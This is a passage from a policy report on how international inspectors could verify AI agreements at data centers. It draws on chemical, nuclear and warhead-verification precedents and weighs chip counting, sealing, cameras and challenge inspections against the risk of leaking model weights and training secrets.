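Tucker gives three reasons why governments hesitate to request an inspection. A request is a serious political accusation, it may expose the spies or intercepted calls behind it, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The last reason is the most closely connected with secrets. A government that fully trusted managed access would have less to fear from a return inspection, so this reluctance may mean that governments trust it less than the British trials would justify. The accuser also risks making a guilty host look innocent, because a host with five days to clean up may leave the inspectors nothing to find.

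Governments have also had milder options. In Syria, the OPCW investigated through a fact-finding mission it set up in 2014 by agreement with the Syrian foreign ministry, according to The Century Foundation. Members have asked for other special missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, adds that it preferred to treat administrative failures as gaps it could help a member fill rather than as non-compliance.

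The availability of these missions probably explains most of the Syrian case, but it explains less about Iran, where the United States neither requested a challenge inspection nor dropped its accusation. Nobody has yet seen managed access used when the host had something to hide and a rival was sure of it. An AI agreement that copied the procedure would depend on a method that governments have tried only in exercises and, in milder forms, on routine visits.

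### Managed access under the nuclear Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more experience with managed access. After it missed Iraq's secret nuclear program, its members agreed in 1997 on a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing inspection agreement. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text.

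Under the protocol, the agency normally gives 24 hours' notice. If its inspectors are already visiting a nuclear site, they can ask to see any other place there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency must give its reasons in writing. If it finds a discrepancy, it must let the host explain before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

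Article 7 lets a host ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security requirements, or to prevent the spread of information that would help someone make nuclear weapons. The agency and the host arrange the details, because the article doesn't specify measures such as shrouding equipment or locking screens. But managed access must not prevent the agency from doing what is needed to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

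This wording favors the inspectors more than the chemical treaty does, because it sets a result the inspection must achieve, while the chemical treaty requires a reasonable effort from the host. At some locations away from nuclear sites, however, a host that is "unable" to provide access may satisfy the agency by other means, which makes the two treaties more alike.

The agency routinely makes visits under the protocol. One reason may be that the visits do not begin with a public accusation by a rival. Another is that inspectors can learn a great deal without seeing much. They can wipe a surface with a cloth and have a laboratory look for particles of uranium or plutonium, and a host can cover its machines without interfering with the test.

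The protocol is a less encouraging precedent for two nuclear-armed rivals. States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons accept all its measures, but the five recognized nuclear-weapon states choose which ones to accept. U.S. law forbids the IAEA to take environmental samples across a wide area in the United States unless the president first makes a determination and reports it to Congress. The most demanding form of managed access therefore does not apply where nuclear powers keep their most important secrets.

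### How to check a warhead without seeing it

American–Russian arms treaties have mostly limited missiles, bombers and submarines, which are large. If a future treaty required the two countries to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to know that each object was a real warhead and not a dummy, while the host would want to keep its design secret. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) calls this a paradox, because inspectors must become highly confident about an object while learning nothing about it.

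One solution is an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret but shows the inspector only an agreed result. The scanner at Votkinsk offered some of this protection by imaging only an agreed part of each missile. For warheads, the usual proposal is to compare each object with a template.

The two sides first accept one warhead as genuine, perhaps because the inspectors picked it at random from a missile on duty. A detector measures the warhead's radiation at several energies, then does the same for each object under inspection. The inspectors never see the counts, only a green light for a match or a red light for a mismatch. Suppose the genuine warhead gives counts of 1,200, 800 and 300, and the two sides agree that each count must match within 5 percent. An object that gives 1,190, 810 and 305 gets a green light. A dummy with less plutonium gives 1,200, 800 and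 90, and gets a red light.

Both sides must trust the same box. A host that built it could hide a switch that turns the light green for a dummy warhead, and an inspecting state that built it could hide a memory chip that stores the counts. Barak and colleagues warn of both risks. Examining the box beforehand helps, but once it has measured a real warhead, the host is unlikely to let the inspectors take it home and open it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, add that information barriers make an inspection system much more complex, and therefore harder for either side to check.

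### The zero-knowledge method

An alternative is never to record the secret. This approach adapts the zero-knowledge proof, which the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. Such a proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015).

In the warhead version, a machine fires neutrons through an object at a grid of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the grid would normally record something like an X-ray picture. Before the test, the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the picture it expects. The picture and its negative add up to the same number at every detector, so the inspector sees a blank image.

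This example shows the arithmetic at one point on the grid. The maximum count of 5,000 comes from the simulations in Glaser and Goldston (2015), and the other numbers are invented. Suppose a real warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through at this point. The host loads the detector with 3,800 before the test, so it reads 5,000 afterward. If the warhead had let 2,000 through, the host would have loaded 3,000, and the reading would still have been 5,000. The inspector therefore can't work back from the reading to the design.

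The host could submit a dummy that lets 1,700 through and load one detector with 3,300, so that the dummy's total is also 5,000. But the inspector decides at random which loaded detector goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test.

| Detector behind the dummy | Reading for the reference warhead | Reading for the dummy |
|---|---|---|
| The one loaded with 3,300 | 3,800 + 1,200 = 5,000 | 3,300 + 1,700 = 5,000 |
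| The one loaded with 3,800 | 3,300 + 1,200 = 4,500 | 3,800 + 1,700 = 5,500 |

The host has to load the detectors before it knows the choice, so a dummy goes undetected half the time. If the host has to repeat the test with freshly loaded detectors, the chance that the dummy goes undetected halves with every round. After five rounds it is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, which agrees with Glaser and Goldston's figure of 95 percent confidence after the fifth round.

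Neutrons arrive at random, so readings around an average of 5,000 typically vary by about 71, the square root of 5,000. A difference of 500 would stand out, but a difference of 50 at one point would not. The host has to load the detectors with the same kind of randomness, because otherwise the size of the variation could reveal how many neutrons came from the warhead.

With this method, a mistake by the host can also reveal secrets. When the objects match, nothing secret remains in the detectors, so the inspector can examine them freely. But if an honest host places a warhead slightly off center, the picture and its negative no longer cancel, and the resulting false alarm may expose part of the warhead's secret outline.

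Two years later, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reported an experiment in which a system confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The detectors contained tiny droplets of superheated liquid that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they needed no electronics that anyone could tamper with. The test objects were arrangements of metal cubes, which are much simpler than warheads.

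*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) proposed a rival method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The method would check an object's shape and isotopes and scramble the result physically, again without electronics or software.

Removing the electronics gives each side fewer parts to doubt, but both still have to trust the same neutron source and detectors. An inspector needs to know, for instance, that the detectors are not rigged to show 5,000 bubbles whatever is in front of them. The inspector can't examine them after the host has loaded them, because by then the negative is as secret as the warhead. The method also cannot prove that the reference warhead is genuine, and if it isn't, every matching dummy will pass. No arms control treaty has yet used either method.

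### What these methods depend on

Trapp writes that inspectors have to turn the legal and political question of whether a state is complying into technical questions that measurements can answer. Examples are whether two objects are the same and whether a sample contains a particular chemical. The narrower the question, the less an instrument has to reveal, but inspectors who ask only narrow questions can miss a violation. They can confirm that two warheads match perfectly without learning about a third one in a cave, and a test for listed chemicals won't detect a new one.

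The answer also has to come from something physical that is hard to fake. Plutonium gives off a known pattern of radiation, and nerve agents break down into recognizable products. A chip holds no comparable trace of what it computed last month, so AI versions of these methods would have to create a record during the computation.

Finally, the site must be able to answer the inspectors' question without revealing its secrets. A chemical plant can show that it makes no nerve agent without revealing its recipe for a pesticide. This is harder at a biodefense laboratory, where the germ that inspectors need to examine may be the very thing the laboratory needs to keep secret.

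## What could an AI company or its government lose to an inspector?

One of the closest things yet to an inspection of an AI laboratory took place at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR data on each stage of training and the computing each stage used, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to a METR statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The company kept the right to redact the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found it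 hard to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

METR had Anthropic's agreement and does not work for a competitor, whereas a treaty inspector might work for a rival government. But METR's question was much broader than whether a training run stayed below a limit, so it needed to see more than an inspector checking only that limit would. The case still suggests that the evidence needed to convince an inspector can largely be the same evidence that would help a competitor.

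A great deal of money depends on these secrets. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the first day's close, according to the Associated Press. That value also reflects its customers, staff and expected growth, and nobody knows what share of it comes from the secrets. A leak that reduced the company's value by 1 percent would cost shareholders about $17.5 billion.

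### Copying a model in 13 minutes

Model weights sit in files on storage servers and in the memory of the chips that train or run the model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, has 671 billion weights, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A trillion is a reasonable round number for a large model. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second would copy in about 13 minutes. They would also fit on a memory card smaller than a thumbnail, though copying them at 100 megabytes a second would take nearly three hours.

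American inspectors measured Soviet missiles at Votkinsk for years, but their government would still have needed a factory to build one. Someone who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. The thief needs chips to run the model, but not very many. Sixteen H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, can hold a trillion one-byte weights with some room to spare. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to sixteen of these chips outside a monitored facility.

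Inspectors could steal weights through equipment they connect or leave behind, such as a camera with a hidden transmitter or a monitoring device plugged into the network, but not by looking at a rack. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running part of a training run to check what the chips did. This could require a copy of the weights from partway through the run, which could also be stolen. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights from theft among the jobs that states need to start early.

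A rival government would probably gain the most from stolen weights. It could remove the model's safeguards, use the model to find ways into other countries' computers, or train it further. If the thief published the weights, anyone could do the same. As Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of weights once they are public. A stolen model loses its commercial value fairly quickly because its owner and other developers release better ones within months, but a government could do a lot of damage with it in that time.

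Current defenses are probably not good enough to stop a determined state. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that used a five-level scale published by RAND. Two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). At that level a laboratory can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. Anthropic replied that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who string together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer could meet that standard.

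### Training methods that fit in a sentence

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models more effectively, are in code, records of experiments and researchers' heads. An inspector could learn one by reviewing code, interviewing a researcher or glancing at a screen of settings. Scher and Thiergart think temporary access to the host's code would make it easier for inspectors to tell what chips are doing from signs such as power use. But that code contains many of the methods the host wants to protect.

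| Secret | Rough size | Time to copy at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Training text of 15 trillion word fragments | 60 terabytes | 13 hours |
| A trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes |
| Code for a training run | 100 megabytes | Under a tenth of a second |
| One training idea | 500 bytes | Less than a millionth of a second |

A host could protect a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the building. For example, if the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were one megabit a second, copying them out would take about three months. The limit would not protect a training idea, because an inspector could remember it and write it down after leaving.

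Such ideas now seem to matter more than the number of chips. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside guess that perhaps 60 or 80 percent of AI progress comes from algorithms.

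Kaplan's figures also show that some of the secrets lie outside pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well in pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. Kaplan uses them to illustrate the improvement possible from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well. A spy who learned only how Anthropic pretrained these models would have missed what made 3.7 Sonnet better.

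How much a stolen method helps depends on the thief's computing power. In an example with made-up numbers from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A rival state with large data centers would therefore gain more from many methods than a small company or a university would.

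That protection weakens if leading models need less computing than outsiders assumed. Ten thousand H100s, running at half their peak speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about 230 days. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. One proposed agreement would have let developers publish their methods, on the assumption that only monitored sites had enough chips to use them. A commenter cautions that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, not all, and that the largest may have used more computing.

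### How long does a stolen method stay useful?

A method for saving computing loses value as other developers find their own, and estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that in older research, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold. The institute's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found a 16- to 60-fold fall per year. A reader objected in the comments that this result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods.

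Suppose a stolen method halves the computing that a training run needs. If other progress reduces the computing needed by a factor of r each year, it will deliver the same saving in 12 × log 2 / log r months.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Months until other progress gives the same saving |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 |
| 16-fold | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 2.0 |

This is only a rough guide, because a good method may keep working alongside newer ones for years. The pace of progress is also changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the errors OpenAI's models make in predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Old methods may therefore become outdated sooner. But when progress is faster, a three-month lead also means a larger lead in capability, so a company may lose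 more from a leak even though the leaked method is useful for less time.

If an agreement caps the size of training runs, the most sensitive secret an inspector learns may be the size of a run. A competitor who knows how much computing went into a model, and can test what the model does, can work out how efficient its developer's methods are. Laboratories usually keep the figure secret for this reason, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. It quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that disclosure would hurt the company competitively but thought the subject had become too important to keep quiet about. Anthropic gave only an upper limit for most of its models, which reveals much less than an exact figure for each and is all an inspector would need to check a cap.

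### Data that belongs to the company and data that doesn't

Training data sits on storage servers, and 60 terabytes is too much for an inspector to smuggle out. The company could more easily lose its secret training recipe, meaning where it got its text, what it discarded, and which tasks it set the model during reinforcement learning. An inspector who asked what a declared run was training on might be shown this recipe.

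A company's data recipe can be worth a lot. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of a public training method and a public body of text from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations and fairly easy tests, so they are weak evidence about how much the leading laboratories gain from their private data. But they make it more likely that a company would lose something valuable by showing inspectors its data recipe.

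Competitors would gain the most from such a recipe, and it probably stays useful longer than a model does, because a good source of text can help train several generations of models. The company might also want to keep the recipe private because authors and publishers have sued several AI developers over the text they trained on, and a list of sources could become evidence in court.

Inspection could also expose customers' data, which the company does not own. When people use a model, their questions and documents pass through the chips' memory and may stay in logs. An inspector who examined a chip's memory could find a hospital's records or a government ministry's draft letter. Intelligence agencies would be more interested in this data than rival laboratories would. Some of it, such as a person's medical history, stays sensitive indefinitely.

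This information has almost nothing to do with whether a training run was too large. A company could avoid much of the problem by keeping the machines that serve customers separate from those that train models. But operators like to switch chips between the two jobs as demand changes, and inspectors would want to confirm that the machines supposedly serving customers were not secretly training a model.

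### What a walk through the building reveals

An inspector who counts chips can't avoid seeing how the operator has arranged them. Cables show which chips exchange data directly, and pipes and power equipment show how the operator cools the chips and how tightly it can pack them. A competitor could copy a good layout, while military planners might be more interested in where the power enters the building. This information loses its value slowly, because a generation of chips lasts for years and a building for decades.

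Written reports can reveal as much as an inspector's visit. Daley warns that even a series of summary reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs its experiments, and that a record of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspecting state can combine such reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published research. It can also keep the reports and reanalyze them when it has better AI, so a report that the host judges harmless today may prove harmful later.

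Visitors also learn about the site's security, such as which doors have guards, what equipment controls the network and who has the administrator's passwords. Iraq faced a similar problem when inspectors asked to enter the office that protected Saddam Hussein. Knowing a weakness is useful only until the host fixes it, but the host first has to realize what the visitors noticed. If the weights are otherwise well hidden, these security details may be the most dangerous thing an inspector could learn, because they make a later theft easier.

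The companies already expect foreign spies to look for such weaknesses. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from American intelligence agencies. The chief executive of Strider, a company that studies state espionage, said large technology firms are targets "in the same way" as countries.

### Discoveries that matter to governments

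On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the American government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

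An inspector at either company that autumn would have been near a secret as valuable as many military ones. The name of a weak algorithm is only a few letters long, but an intelligence agency that knew it could set its own mathematicians and models to work on the right problem. Stolen weights might be even more valuable, because the thief could use the model to look for further weaknesses that its owner had not yet found.

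This secret will soon lose part of its value. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer cryptography without these weaknesses in the first half of 2027. But Faisal notes that, according to the National Security Agency (NSA), foreign governments are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A message intercepted in 2026 therefore stays at risk however quickly its sender upgrades. Other countries may also make the discovery themselves. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding similar things.

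A drug company that opposed inspectors in the 1990s was mainly protecting its profits, whereas an AI company may hold something its government considers a matter of defense. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of leading AI laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. A government that accepted this argument would find it harder to let a rival's inspectors in, even if the company agreed and was compensated.

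Some laboratories and data centers also work directly for intelligence agencies or the armed forces. An inspector who saw this work could learn what a military is planning, though the host can usually move it elsewhere.

### What rivals already know

Large data centers and their power supplies show up in satellite pictures, and chip makers report their sales. Outsiders can therefore already estimate where the biggest sites are, how much electricity they use and how many chips exist. An inspector could make these estimates more certain, but would reveal little that a rival's intelligence service could not have worked out for itself.

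Many training methods are also public. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs the methods used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with public weights. DeepSeek even disclosed that V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours. A country needs no spies to use the best models with public weights, which are some months behind the best closed ones. It only has to pay for the chips to run them.

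Rivals can also learn from a closed model by using it. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports a warning from the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA that Chinese companies are doing this to American models. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) quotes the agencies as calling the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". Distillation requires only an ordinary user's access, though it doesn't yield the original weights and the copy is usually worse.

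Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers. If the security reviews are roughly right, a capable intelligence service may already have stolen some of the information an inspector would be suspected of seeking. No public evidence establishes how much, if any, has been stolen.

### How much would an inspector add?

The harm from an inspection is the extra loss it causes, which depends on how well the host already guards its secrets. Suppose a rival has a 30 percent chance of stealing a model by hacking within a year, and inspections open a separate route with a 10 percent chance of success. The total chance of theft rises by 7 points, to 37 percent. If the company improved its defenses until hacking had only a 2 percent chance of success, the same inspections would add almost 10 points and replace hacking as the main danger.

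Weak security is therefore a poor argument for relaxed inspection rules, even though it makes inspection seem to add little risk for now. Laboratories and governments are trying to fix their security, and an agreement would have to last beyond that. Stronger defenses might also protect against inspectors, but only if they covered people allowed inside the building.

The added risk to model weights could be small if inspectors never connected anything to the machines that hold them. Algorithmic secrets would be harder to protect. A researcher who leaves for a competitor usually knows one part of the work and may face a lawsuit for sharing it. An inspector with access to code could see how the parts fit together, might visit several companies in a year, and would probably have legal immunity, as observers in Antarctica do. The inspector's information would also be current, whereas published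 methods have often been in use for some time before publication.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic evidently thinks outsiders can examine its work closely without ruining its business. But it redacted METR's report before anyone else could read it, and a rival government probably wouldn't let the host edit what its inspectors brought home.

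The two sides would not lose equally either. A country that is behind can learn more from the leader's methods than the leader can learn from the follower's. China might worry more about its chips, because American export controls restrict which ones it can buy, and an inspector who counted China's chips would learn how well the controls were working.

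## How could inspectors enter a data center without seeing its secrets?

How much inspectors need to see depends on what the host claims. They can confirm from outside that a data center stands where the host declared it, but they may need the host's code and data to confirm that a training run followed an agreed plan.

| Claim | What an inspector must see | What that exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The site exists as declared | The outside of the building, its power supply and its cooling equipment | Little that satellites haven't already photographed |
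| The chips are all there | Serial numbers on a random sample of chips | The exact number and type of chips, and how tightly the host packs them |
| There are no hidden rooms | Every room, compared with the building plans | The layout, the security arrangements and any unrelated work in the building |
| No training run passed the limit | Records of what the chips did, or measurements of their power use and network traffic | The size and timing of runs, and perhaps some code |
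| A declared run followed its declared plan | Code, training data and saved copies of the weights | Training methods, the data recipe and the model itself |

Checking the claims further down the table exposes more sensitive information, because the first three are about a building and its contents, and the last two are about the work that makes a laboratory valuable. The order can differ between sites. For example, a tour of a building that also holds an intelligence agency's computers might reveal more than a list of run sizes would.

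People can check the first three claims by looking. But Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors at a data center could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity. The last two claims therefore need monitoring devices or cryptographic checks. Physical inspection still matters for them, because a device attached to one chip provides no information about chips in a room the inspectors don't know about.

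### Before the chips arrive

A new data center contains almost nothing secret until the operator installs the computers. The host could therefore give inspectors the plans before construction starts and let them visit at a few stages, such as before workers pour the floor, before they close up the walls, and when the transformers arrive. Inspectors would look for tunnels, sealed-off spaces, and cables or cooling pipes larger than the declared chips need. Once the building is in use, they would only have to check that it still matches the plans. For example, if the building is 200 meters long but the rooms and walls along that length add up to 190, the host would have to explain the other ten.

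The IAEA already checks the design of nuclear plants while states are building them. It also publishes guidelines that help builders make plants easier to inspect, as Scher and colleagues note.

Letting inspectors in during construction has its own dangers. In the 1980s the United States found that Soviet builders had put listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow. Inspectors would not be doing the building, but a host would still want to escort them and make sure they left nothing behind. The building plans also show where the power comes in, so the host might let inspectors study them only at the site.

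### Counting and sealing the chips

Inspectors need a list of chips to check their count against. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each state would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, including the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and how they are connected. States would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks in advance. The connections are probably the most revealing part of the register, and inspectors don't need them to count chips.

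After checking a server, an inspector can put a numbered seal across its case that tears if anyone opens it. On the next visit, the inspector only has to look at the seal. The IAEA uses more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. But computers need repairs much more often than stored uranium does. If 5 percent of a site's 50,000 chips fail in a year, technicians will open about seven sealed servers a day, and someone has to watch them and attach new seals. Under the draft, a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction, so a host can't write off good chips as scrap.

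A host could also remove real chips and put their labels on dummies. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined state. Inspectors could take a few chips apart to check that they are genuine, which would cost about $310,000 for ten H100s at the 2025 price. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI. The top level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of this kind, and monitoring meant to catch active deception, but the scheme's designers consider it not yet feasible. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could count chips reliably if a government were trying hard to fool them.

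### Cameras, gates and resident inspectors

Cameras can monitor the racks between visits. Most data centers already have them, but Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors would want to install their own. A camera pointed down an aisle would also record screens, cabling and staff faces. The host can limit this by fixing each camera on a group of sealed racks, storing the recordings in a cabinet that opens only with both sides' keys, and letting inspectors watch them only on site. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI model both sides trust could search the video for violations, so fewer people would have to watch it.

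The host will worry that a camera contains a hidden transmitter. The inspectors could bring twenty identical cameras and let the host choose ten at random to take apart. The inspectors would then install the other ten.

Inspectors could check what enters and leaves through the gate, as the Americans did at the Votkinsk missile plant. This is harder at a data center because an AI chip fits in a backpack, while a missile leaves by rail. Large thefts would still be noticeable if the chips were left in their servers. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 500 chips in their servers weigh roughly eight tonnes. But the host could strip out the chips and carry them away a few at a time, and the gate inspectors would then depend on the seals and cameras inside.

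Some inspectors would have to live nearby. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear power plants. Inspectors who stay at the perimeter see deliveries and shift changes but no screens. Over several years, though, they may get to know the staff, which would worry the host's counterintelligence service. For inspectors who must read code, Scher and Thiergart consider a stricter arrangement, in which they live at the site with limited contact with home until the secrets they have seen are out of date, which could take months or a couple of years. It may be hard to find good engineers who would agree to this, and their own government might doubt reports from people it couldn't speak to freely.

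### One visit, from notice to report

Suppose a host has declared 50,000 H100s in 6,250 servers, and the inspectors give 24 hours' notice of a visit. The host uses the day to lock screens, clear desks and hang covers over the racks to hide the cabling. It can't easily replace missing chips with ones borrowed from another site, because the treaty requires two weeks' notice of transfers and inspectors at the gate would see the truck delivering them.

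The inspectors arrive without phones, watches or laptops and use only equipment that the host has examined. They first read the electricity meter. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, so a site with 50,000 declared chips should draw about 60 when it is busy. A reading of 75 would suggest about 12,500 undeclared chips, or other heavy equipment that the host must explain. But 500 missing chips would change the reading by only 1 percent, too little to notice, so the inspectors also need to count the chips.

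Checking all 50,000 chips would take weeks, so the team checks a random sample. To keep either side from steering the choice, each secretly writes down a number, they reveal the two numbers together, and a program uses the sum to pick chips from the register. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n chips includes none of the missing ones is about (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the team needs a sample large enough to reduce that probability to 0.05.

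| Chips missing | Sample needed | Time the missing chips would need for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10 percent) | 29 | 5 days |
| 500 (1 percent) | 298 | 46 days |
| 50 (0.1 percent) | about 2,900 | 15 months |
| 17 (0.03 percent) | about 8,100 | 3.7 years |

The last column assumes that the chips run at half their peak speed and uses the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. Seventeen chips is one more than the draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored site. To catch a loss that small, a team has to check a sixth of the site's chips, but the stolen chips would need almost four years to exceed the operations limit. A sample of about 300 chips is a reasonable compromise if teams return about once a month. Sampling individual chips works equally well whether the host has emptied a few racks or taken one chip from each of many.

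Escorts lead three pairs of inspectors along marked routes. At each chosen server, a technician opens a flap in the cover and pulls the server out, and the inspectors read one serial number, check the old seal and attach a new one. At five minutes per chip, the three pairs can check 300 chips in about eight hours. If each server is out of use for an hour, the host loses 2,400 of the 1.2 million chip-hours available that day. The loss may be larger, because removing one server can halt a training run that uses thousands of them. The host would therefore want the inspectors to wait for a planned pause.

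Suppose two serial numbers don't match the register. The host explains that the original chips failed and shows them to the team in a locked storeroom. Meanwhile, two other inspectors measure randomly chosen rooms and check the measurements against the plans.

The team then fills in a form that both governments agreed on in advance. The form lists the sample size, the number of mismatches, the host's explanations for them, and any places the team could not enter. The host reads it before the team leaves. Unlike METR's report on Anthropic, a form like this contains little to redact.

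The inspectors can now be fairly confident that the host has not moved hundreds of chips elsewhere. But they know almost nothing about how the chips have been used, and 50,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit in about 11 hours. The covers hide the cabling, which would help show whether the operator has linked the chips for a large training run.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes even narrower visits. Inspectors would go only to the largest clusters, and might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. This would expose very little, but *Summary* (2026), a short version of Scher and Thiergart's study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that watching only large data centers gives cheats a reason to spread a training run over many small ones.

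### Visits to suspected sites

Counting declared chips doesn't reveal undeclared ones. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide a data center, such as building it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant, where nobody would notice the electricity it used. A site with 5,000 chips needs no more power than about 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide many such sites and link them. They suggest that splitting a run that uses 100,000 chips among twenty sites might raise its cost by 30 percent, which a government could afford.

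The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections in these cases. The host must open a suspected site within 24 hours, and until then officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the accuser and the host must approve the inspectors. No state has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

Managed access should work fairly well because inspectors only need to know whether the building holds a large number of AI chips. They could measure its power and cooling from outside, then look into randomly chosen rooms from the doorway without going near a screen. The host could not easily remove the chips, because 5,000 H100s and their servers weigh about 80 tonnes and inspectors would be watching the exits.

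The draft has a serious weakness, however. Its Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and at first the council has only two members, the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own sites, and would learn of the request before the 24 hours began. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Under the draft, inspectors must also pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the treaty's technical body must give everything it receives to both governments, including any secret that ends up in its files by accident.

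### Separate buildings for AI chips

Many of these problems are worse when AI chips share a site with other secret work. Scher and Thiergart advise states to build AI data centers apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites. Inspectors would then see fewer unrelated secrets. They could also compare the electricity bill with the number of chips, which doesn't work if other machines that use a lot of power share the meter. If a state had to shut down its AI chips in an emergency, it could cut the power without switching off other computers.

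This is compartmentalization by location, which arms control has used before. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites, which made monitoring easier.

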